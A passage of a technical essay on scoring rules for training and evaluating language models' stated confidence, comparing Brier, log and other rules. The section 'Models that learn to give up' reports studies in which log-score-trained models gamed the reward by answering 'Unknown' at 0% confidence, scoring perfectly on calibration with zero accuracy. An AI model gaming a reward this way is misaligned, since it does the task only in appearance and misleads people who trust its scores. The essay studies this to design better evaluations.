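This always rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the log score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

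and its derivative is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)). The derivative is negative as long as p/(1 − p) is below 1/e, which means for p below 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%. The expected reward therefore falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.313 at 26.9%, then rises, and gets back to 0 only at 64.8%.

| Chance of being right, stated honestly | Expected reward with Brier | Expected reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
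| 5% | 0.003 | −0.149 |
| 25% | 0.063 | −0.312 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.193 |
| 60% | 0.360 | −0.073 |
| 70% | 0.490 | 0.089 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under the log score, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns more than one with a 25% chance. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns more than any honest attempt with less than a 64.8% chance of being right. A model can nearly always give such an answer by writing "unknown" or naming something absurd.

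Damani and colleagues prove that their Brier reward has two properties. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Among answers with honestly stated confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. They then extend the result to other proper scores. Let S(p, 1) be the loss for a right answer stated at p, S(p, 0) the loss for a wrong one, and λ the reward for being right. An honest model never gains by choosing a less accurate answer if and only if

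S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

A small increase in the chance of being right turns some wrong answers into right ones. Each such change adds λ to the reward but changes the penalty from S(p, 0) to S(p, 1). For the Brier score, the penalty changes by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough to offset it. For the log score, the penalty changes by ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough for every p.

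The infinite penalty for a right answer at 0% confidence causes this failure, not the one for a wrong answer at 100%. When stated confidence is very low, the log-score penalty for a right answer is larger than the point awarded for correctness.

Clipping bounds the log score, so a large enough λ exists. It has to be at least ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.60 for ε = 0.01 and 6.91 for ε = 0.001. That is almost exactly the largest penalty, ln(1/ε), so the reward for a right answer has to be about as large as the penalty for the worst confidence error. If a right answer earns only one point, the developer would have to clip at 27%, which would make the score useless for most purposes.

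### Models that learn to give up

Damani and colleagues tested this incentive on a prediction task with five possible outcomes of unknown probability. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, with 0% confidence. When trained with the Brier score, the model was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. At that success rate, an honest attempt earns about 0.12 under the Brier reward and −0.30 under the log reward. The model trained with the log score soon answered −1 at 0% confidence on nearly every task. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0.00.

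This extreme result didn't occur on the question-answering test HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the version they trained on, so many questions were hard to answer.

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point for a right answer only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% |
| Point and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% |
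| Point and log score | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% |

The log-trained model was 2.6 points less accurate than the Brier-trained one, but its accuracy did not collapse. On 1,000 test questions, that gap is little more than one standard error if the models' errors are independent, so it may be due to chance. Both confidence rewards greatly reduced the overconfidence that comes from rewarding only correct answers. The model trained on correctness alone stated confidence levels almost entirely between 90% and 100%, while the Brier-trained model used the whole scale, with many between 40% and 80%.

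The Brier score can also fail as a training reward. When Damani and colleagues removed the point for correctness and rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the response after the answer, much as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do, accuracy stayed at 62%.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much clearer evidence of giving up. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, with many different rewards on four datasets, including two of math problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random. The table shows the model's accuracy on some of the test questions.

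| Reward | HotpotQA, sources removed: easy | HotpotQA, sources removed: hard | BigMath: hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Point and Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Point and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Point and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Point and log score divided by 5.31 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 53.3% |

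When sources were removed from HotpotQA, the log-trained model kept about a third of its accuracy on easy questions and a tenth on hard ones. This fits the theory, since the model's chance of answering correctly is more likely to fall below the 64.8% threshold on a hard question. Near the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the original HotpotQA, its accuracy was 64.7%, only a point lower than with the correctness reward alone. Damani and colleagues had suggested that whether a model gives up depends on the data and the model's size. These results fit that view, although the two studies also differ in their training methods.

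Doubling the Brier score also creates an incentive to give up. The expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%, but this affects fewer questions than under the log score. Dividing the log score by 5.31, the natural logarithm of 202, nearly removes the incentive. It remains only when the chance of a correct answer is below 1 in 203, and Tan and colleagues suggest clipping there to remove it completely. With both changes, however, the largest penalty is about one point, the same as under the Brier score, so the log score loses most of its severity.

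### Keeping the steep penalty for confident errors

A developer can keep an unlimited penalty for a wrong 100% without rewarding surrender, because only the penalty for a right 0% creates that incentive. Tan and colleagues propose a hybrid reward that gives

p for a right answer, and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one.

A right answer at 0% confidence now earns 0 instead of minus infinity, but the reward for a wrong answer still falls without limit as p approaches 100%. An honest model's expected reward is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which increases with p. In the family of weights on decision thresholds that Buja and colleagues describe, this reward has α = 1 and β = 0, so it weights low thresholds like the Brier score and high ones like the log score. It still needs an ε at the top of the scale to keep the penalty finite.

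The hybrid can also be derived from a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. On average, answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose a model that states confidence p answers whenever t is below p and abstains otherwise. Averaging its reward over all t from 0 to 1 gives the formula above. If its answer is certain to be wrong, the model can score at most 0, by stating 0% and so always abstaining. If the answer has any chance of being right, the model can average more than 0. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a different reward over the thresholds and gets the same combination as Damani and colleagues, a point for a right answer combined with the Brier score.

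The argument for a steep penalty is that overconfidence can be detected from fewer answers. Suppose a model writes 100% for answers that have a 95% chance of being right. Writing 95% would earn more on average, but each answer gives the reward for only one figure, and most of the variation comes from whether the answer happened to be right. Under the log score with ε = 0.001, the average rewards differ by 0.148 nats, and it takes about 490 answers at each figure for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Under the Brier score, they differ by only 0.0025, and it takes about 55,000. Multiplying the Brier reward by a constant wouldn't help, because the noise would grow by the same factor.

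No published comparison shows that this advantage leads to fewer wrong answers stated with certainty. Damani and colleagues found a higher calibration error with the log score than with the Brier score, but neither they nor Tan and colleagues count wrong answers given at 100%. In event forecasting, the question fixes the event, so the model can't choose an easier one. On this task, the versions of GPT-OSS-120B trained on the two scores performed almost equally when measured by either score.

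The hybrid's results are mixed too. On BigMath, Tan and colleagues found that models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with the Brier reward, and both were well calibrated. But on the easy DeepMath questions, accuracy was 33.1% with the hybrid and 51.1% with the Brier reward, even though the hybrid gives no incentive to answer wrongly. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little reward for progress on difficult questions. If a model states its true chance of success, raising that chance from 0% to 40% increases the expected reward by 0.09 with the hybrid, 0.16 with the Brier reward and 0.40 with the correctness point alone.

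A reward can therefore have the right optimum and still train a model badly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found a similar trade-off when training models to answer only if their confidence reached a stated target. The same decision rule was best under all its rewards, but settings that made the model respond more strongly to the target also made training less stable. The study treats calibration gains as less desirable if accuracy falls.

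### Training on every possible figure at once

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning and train directly on the probabilities of the confidence tokens. The model answers a question, and the software reads off the probability mᵢ that it will write each figure i from 0 to N, where N is 100 for percentages. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

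Σ mᵢ (y − i/N)²,

which is the average Brier score over all the figures the model might have written. Li and colleagues call it the tokenized Brier score. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected loss is

Σ mᵢ [(q − i/N)² + q(1 − q)].

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every figure, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to q. This result is the paper's theorem.

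The log score can't replace the Brier score in this sum without a modification such as clipping, because the loss would be infinite on every training example. The softmax gives every figure some probability, so the sum would always include an infinite penalty multiplied by a positive probability. That penalty would come from the figure 0 when the answer is right and from 100 when it is wrong, even if the model never wrote either figure.

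This method also removes most of the log score's advantage in detecting overconfidence, because it scores every confidence figure against the same outcome. In the earlier example, showing that 95% is better than 100% now takes about 300 answers under the Brier score and about 140 under the clipped log score.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other datasets. The table gives averages over all five datasets.

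| Model | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The improvement varied between tests. Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but Qwen's on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 0.130. Training used 2,000 answers and took four minutes on four graphics processors. Bani-Harouni and colleagues needed seven days on one processor of the same type, although they trained on different data and for longer.

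The method requires access to token probabilities during training, which rules out many commercial models. Li and colleagues partly avoid this limitation by training Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidences.

As with the reward of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, a perfectly trained model would still sometimes write 100%, because that answer gives the lowest expected loss whenever the model's belief rounds to 100%.

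## Which rule, which bound and which figures should an evaluation report?

Clipping puts a limit on the log score from outside. Some proper rules have a finite worst penalty of their own, so they need no ε and leave no ties among reports near certainty. The Brier score is the most familiar of them. Decision Science News (2009) names the spherical score, along with the quadratic and logarithmic ones, as the three popular proper rules. For a yes/no claim, the spherical penalty is

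The spherical penalty for an answer given with confidence p is 1 − p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if the answer is right and 1 − (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if it is wrong.

The beta family, which varies the weights on decision thresholds, supplies many more. With the sign reversed to make them losses, Raghu and colleagues give its penalties as

The penalty for a stated confidence p is ∫ c^(α−1)(1 − c)^β dc from p to 1 for a right answer, and ∫ c^α(1 − c)^(β−1) dc from 0 to p for a wrong one.

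Both integrals stay finite if α and β are above zero. For Beta(2,4), the member that Raghu and colleagues report beside the log and Brier scores, they come to

(1 − p)⁵/5 − (1 − p)⁶/6 and p³/3 − 3p⁴/4 + 3p⁵/5 − p⁶/6.

The largest penalties are 1/30 for stating 0% confidence in a right answer and 1/60 for stating 100% confidence in a wrong one. Even poor scores look small on this scale. Raghu and colleagues report a mean loss of 0.0082 for recalibrated forecasts on Tau2-Bench, but a forecaster who stated the 44.3% success rate at every step would have had a lower loss, about 0.0076.

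The next table rescales each rule so that a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence receives a penalty of 1. Beta(4,2) is the mirror image of Beta(2,4), and Beta(½,½) lies between the log and Brier scores.

| Rule | Wrong at 50% | Wrong at 90% | Wrong at 99% | Right at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Beta(2,4) | 0.66 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2 |
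| Beta(4,2) | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Beta(½,½) | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Log score clipped at ε = 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1 |

Beta(2,4) is a poor choice for an evaluator who worries about false certainty. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating 100% instead of 90% raises the expected loss by only 0.00003 on this scale, compared with 0.01 under the Brier score. Raghu and colleagues suggest giving β the larger value to emphasize agents that overrate their chances, but this puts most of the weight on thresholds around 25%. The rule therefore mainly penalizes overstatements such as stating 50% when the chance is 10%.

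The spherical score doesn't help much either. It weights thresholds near 50% about 2.8 times as heavily as those near 0% or 100%, so it is even more lenient at those extremes than the Brier score.

Beta(½,½) comes closest to the log score. Its penalty for a wrong answer is arcsin √p − √(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds π/2, and it separates 99% from 100% about as strongly as a log score clipped at 0.005. It is strictly proper over the whole scale. But readers couldn't compare the result with published scores or interpret it as a likelihood.

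The Brier score, which is bounded, is the sensible default, and the log score is worth adding when extreme probabilities matter. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

### A scale without 0% and 100%

An evaluator can also keep the log score and forbid answers of 0% and 100%, the two that can make it infinite. Scoring stated probabilities is much older than language models. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) describes ways of scoring exams so that students maximize their expected score only by reporting their honest degrees of belief. In *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement* (1974), a report for the US defence research agency ARPA, Shuford and Brown hoped that such exams would teach students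 to communicate uncertainty in numbers.

An exam scored with the log rule needs a floor under the probabilities. A floor that still gives full credit for 100% caps the loss, which rewards exaggeration. Limiting answers to between 1% and 99% avoids this.

The benchmark *ForecastBench* (2024) accepts forecasts from 0 to 1 with both ends included, which is safe because it uses the Brier score.

Word scales can also exclude 0% and 100%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). If an evaluator scores each class at its midpoint, the lowest and highest probabilities are 5% and 95%, and the largest log loss is 3.00 nats. To maximize its expected score under this rule, a model should choose the top class when its confidence is at least 90.8%, close to the printed boundary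 of 90%.

Restricting the scale also removes distinctions. On the ten-class scale, beliefs of 91% and 99.9% receive the same score, which defeats the purpose if the evaluator chose the log score to distinguish extreme probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, instead prompts for four decimal places "without unnecessary rounding". The highest figure below 1 is then 0.9999, which carries a penalty of 9.21 nats if the answer is wrong.

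A model may also ignore the limits. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether to treat a forbidden "100" as invalid or read it as 99, which is the same as clipping at 0.01.

### Averages that reward exaggeration

Scoring a model by the median or trimmed mean of its log losses rewards it for exaggerating its confidence, and so does leaving out the items with infinite loss. Both the median and the trimmed mean are common remedies among statisticians when a few items dominate a mean.

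Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. If it states 90% every time, its median log loss is 0.105 nats. If it states 100% every time, about 900 answers have a loss of zero, so the median is zero. The median therefore rewards stating 100% whenever the model is likely to get more than half of the questions right.

On 1,000 questions, a trimmed mean that drops the worst 5% of items removes 50 of the model's 100 or so wrong answers. Of the 950 items left, 900 are right, so a model that states the same confidence on every question would score best with 94.7%. If the model had a 97% chance of being right on each question, trimming would remove all 30 or so wrong answers, and always stating 100% would get a perfect score.

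Dropping the items with infinite loss is even worse. A model that always states 100% then has a mean log loss of zero even if it gets 900 of the 1,000 questions wrong, because the evaluator discards every error. An evaluator can safely leave these items out of the mean only by first ranking the models on how many errors they made with complete certainty. Code that averages only the finite values can make this mistake without warning.

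Properness applies to the expected score on one item. It carries over to the whole test under the ordinary mean, which gives every item the same weight whatever its loss. With a median or trimmed mean, an item's loss determines whether it counts, so properness no longer carries over.

A prize for first place can also remove the incentive to forecast honestly, even when the score is an ordinary mean. Paleka and colleagues warn that many forecasting questions depend on a single event, such as an election. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win and every question is about a consequence of the result. An honest forecaster states 50% throughout and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster picks a winner and states 90% or 10% on each question to match, scoring 0.01 if the pick is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The second forecaster's expected score is 0.41, much worse than the honest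 forecaster's, but the second forecaster wins half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess counts for less. Shuford and Brown had already considered how cutoff scores and prizes might change students' behaviour.

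### Three ways to choose ε

An evaluator who clips probabilities should have a reason for the value of ε. One choice is half the step of the answer scale. On whole percentages this gives ε = 0.005, which treats "100" as 99.5%, the lowest probability that rounds to it. The penalty for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence is then 5.30 nats. On a scale from 0 to 10, ε is 0.05 and the penalty is 3.00 nats. With four decimal places, ε is 0.00005 and the penalty is 9.90 nats.

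This choice slightly favours answers of 0% or 100%. With whole percentages and ε = 0.005, answering 100 has a better expected score than answering 99 once the model's belief exceeds 99.28%, whereas ordinary rounding would switch to 100 at 99.5%. Setting ε to 0.002 moves the switch almost exactly to 99.5%.

The bound can also depend on the length of the test. A model with a true error rate of ε gets n answers right in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn), which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3/ε. A claim of 99.9% therefore needs about 3,000 straight successes to support it, more than a test of a few hundred items can provide. Setting the bound ε to 1/n keeps the penalty roughly within what a test of that length can support. One wrong answer at 100% confidence then adds ln(n)/n to the mean penalty, or 0.026 nats on 200 items. The disadvantage is that scores from tests of different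 lengths aren't comparable, because the penalty for that answer is 5.30 nats on a test of 200 items and 8.52 on a test of 5,000.

The third candidate for ε is the answer key's error rate, η. Clipping at ε = η scores a stated 100% as if it were 1 − η, the best confidence to report for a model that knows every answer. However, evaluators usually learn η only by auditing the key, often after the results are in.

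Sánchez's test of financial questions shows how much the three can differ. It required whole percentages on 41 questions, and a later check against the source documents found two of them defective. The last column uses the earlier estimate that Gemini-3.1-Pro stated certainty and was wrong in about 15 of 122 clean answers.

| Basis | ε | Penalty per certain error (nats) | Added to the mean by 15 certain errors |
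|---|---|---|---|
| Half the scale's step | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.65 |
| One over 41 questions | 0.024 | 3.71 | 0.46 |
| Two defective questions in 41 | 0.049 | 3.02 | 0.37 |

The largest ε is about ten times the smallest. The third ε is also very uncertain, because finding two defective questions in 41 is consistent with a defect rate from about 1% to 16%, and a defective question doesn't always reverse the outcome. Each question was asked three times, but the repeated answers are too closely related to justify an ε of 1/123.

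Even so, these choices matter less than having a reason for the bound. They change the contribution of the 15 errors by a factor of 1.8. With scikit-learn's default bound for 64-bit numbers, the same errors would add 4.4 nats.

Half the confidence scale's step is the best default bound for the main result. It depends only on the prompt, so the evaluator can fix it before running any model and use the same bound on tests of different lengths. With whole percentages it is 0.5%, which equals 1/n on a 200-item test. If the answer key's error rate turns out to be higher than 0.5%, the evaluator can publish a second log loss with that rate as the bound, without changing the first.

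### Does telling the model the rule stop it from saying 100%?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the rule in the prompt, using the same points as the quiz behind the hybrid training reward. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Experiments give little reason to expect models to respond precisely to prompts of this kind. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but the rate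 fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the threshold and the probability that an answer was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models seem to respond more. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

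These rules score the decision to answer, not the stated confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested eleven frontier models with prompts that stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above a 99% chance of being right, but the prompts didn't ask for a confidence figure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) and *I-CALM* state the points and also ask for a confidence figure. In both, the points depend only on whether the model answers and whether it is right, so a model that has decided to answer loses nothing by writing 100%.

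The closest experiment to a real test concerns the Brier score. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a given condition, using 200 cases from each of four medical datasets. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that the figure would be evaluated by squared error. The figures from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the standard prompt, while Llama-4 Scout's changed much more. Squared error penalizes a wrong 100% only slightly more than a wrong 99%, so this result is weak evidence of how models would react to a log penalty.

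*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks for probabilities under a proper scoring rule, then compares them with the beliefs implied by the model's decisions at many thresholds. The stated probabilities and implied beliefs agreed more closely when GPT-5.5 used medium reasoning than when it used none. A model's response to a stated rule may therefore depend on how much it reasons before answering.

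Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether models stop saying 100% when they are told about a log penalty. A good experiment would vary the size of the penalty and keep the rest of the prompt the same, because Moon's results suggest that a warning can change behaviour through its wording alone. A coarse scale would make the effect easier to detect, because the Brier and log scores differ more in how confident a model must be before the top value is its best report. On a scale from 0 to 10, 10 is the best report once the model's belief reaches 95% under the Brier score, but only once it reaches 99.7% under a log score clipped at 10⁻¹⁵. On a scale of whole percentages, the thresholds for reporting 100% are 99.5% and 99.97%.

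The experiment should also check whether models overreact by stating too little confidence. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) speculates that the log score's very large penalties could make people in training too afraid to state high confidence. A model that replaced every 100% with 80% would no longer make errors at 100% confidence, but its figures could be less useful.

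Until such evidence exists, the prompt should at least define the ends of the scale, stating that "100" will count as complete certainty. Whether it should also state the penalty depends on the purpose of the test. If users won't mention a scoring rule, figures collected without one are a better guide to what they will see.

### Reading the figures

A parser has to turn each reply into a probability, and "1" can mean 1% or 100%. If it means 100% and the parser reads 1%, the penalty for a right answer is 4.61 nats instead of zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.01 nats, so an error made with 100% confidence disappears from the results. The opposite mistake turns a wrong answer given 1% confidence into an error made with 100% confidence. Moon reads a number as a proportion if it has a decimal point and is at most 1, and otherwise as a percentage, so "1.0" means 100% and "1" means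 1%. Any such rule will sometimes be wrong. Requiring a percent sign and checking every figure of 1 or less by hand would settle most cases.

The parser should check that each probability is between 0 and 1 before clipping it. If it doesn't divide by 100, a stated 60% enters the calculation as 60, and clipping turns it into 1 − ε. Every answer above 0% then appears almost certain, and the program reports no error. A reply of "110" should count as malformed, not as 100%.

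The meaning of zero can also be unclear. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define 0 as certainty that the answer is wrong, while the *I-CALM* prompt defines it as "completely unsure". A model that follows the second definition and writes 0 for a guess would receive an infinite log loss if the guess were right, even though the 0 meant only that the model was unsure.

Evaluators should not drop replies with missing or malformed figures without reporting it, but they can bound the effect. If 20 of 1,000 replies are unreadable, those replies could add anything from zero to 0.106 nats to the mean at ε = 0.005. The reason a figure is missing also matters. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score refusals as a guess at 25%, but most refusals on their word-lookup questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, which doesn't indicate how sure the models were.

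An agent's run can also end without an outcome to score. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, Raghu and colleagues had 163 finished runs and 145 that hit the step limit. For one confidence measure based on token probabilities, the mean log loss was 2.53 nats on the finished runs and 4.59 nats when the unfinished runs were included as failures. The Brier score rose less, from 0.31 to 0.43.

### What to publish

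Paleka and colleagues recommend computing at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score, since each has weaknesses. They illustrate the weakness of calibration with an election for pope among 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal 1%, while another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
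|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10% for five favourites, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The second forecast is more useful and does better on both proper scores, but its calibration error is worse. The measures can also rank models differently in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the version trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error, while the version trained on the Brier score had the highest AUROC.

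An evaluation of stated confidence should publish:

- the value of ε and the reason for it, fixed before any model runs, with clipping on both sides
- the number of answers at exactly 0% and exactly 100%, and how many of them were certain errors
- the mean log loss at several values of ε, for example 0.01, 0.005, 0.001 and 10⁻⁶
- the mean Brier score and a measure of calibration
- the base-rate reference for the Brier score and the log loss
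- the full prompt, the parsing rule, and the number of missing or malformed figures with the reasons for them
- the data for each item, meaning the figure as the model wrote it, the probability the parser read and the recorded outcome, which an evaluator can release even when the questions have to stay private
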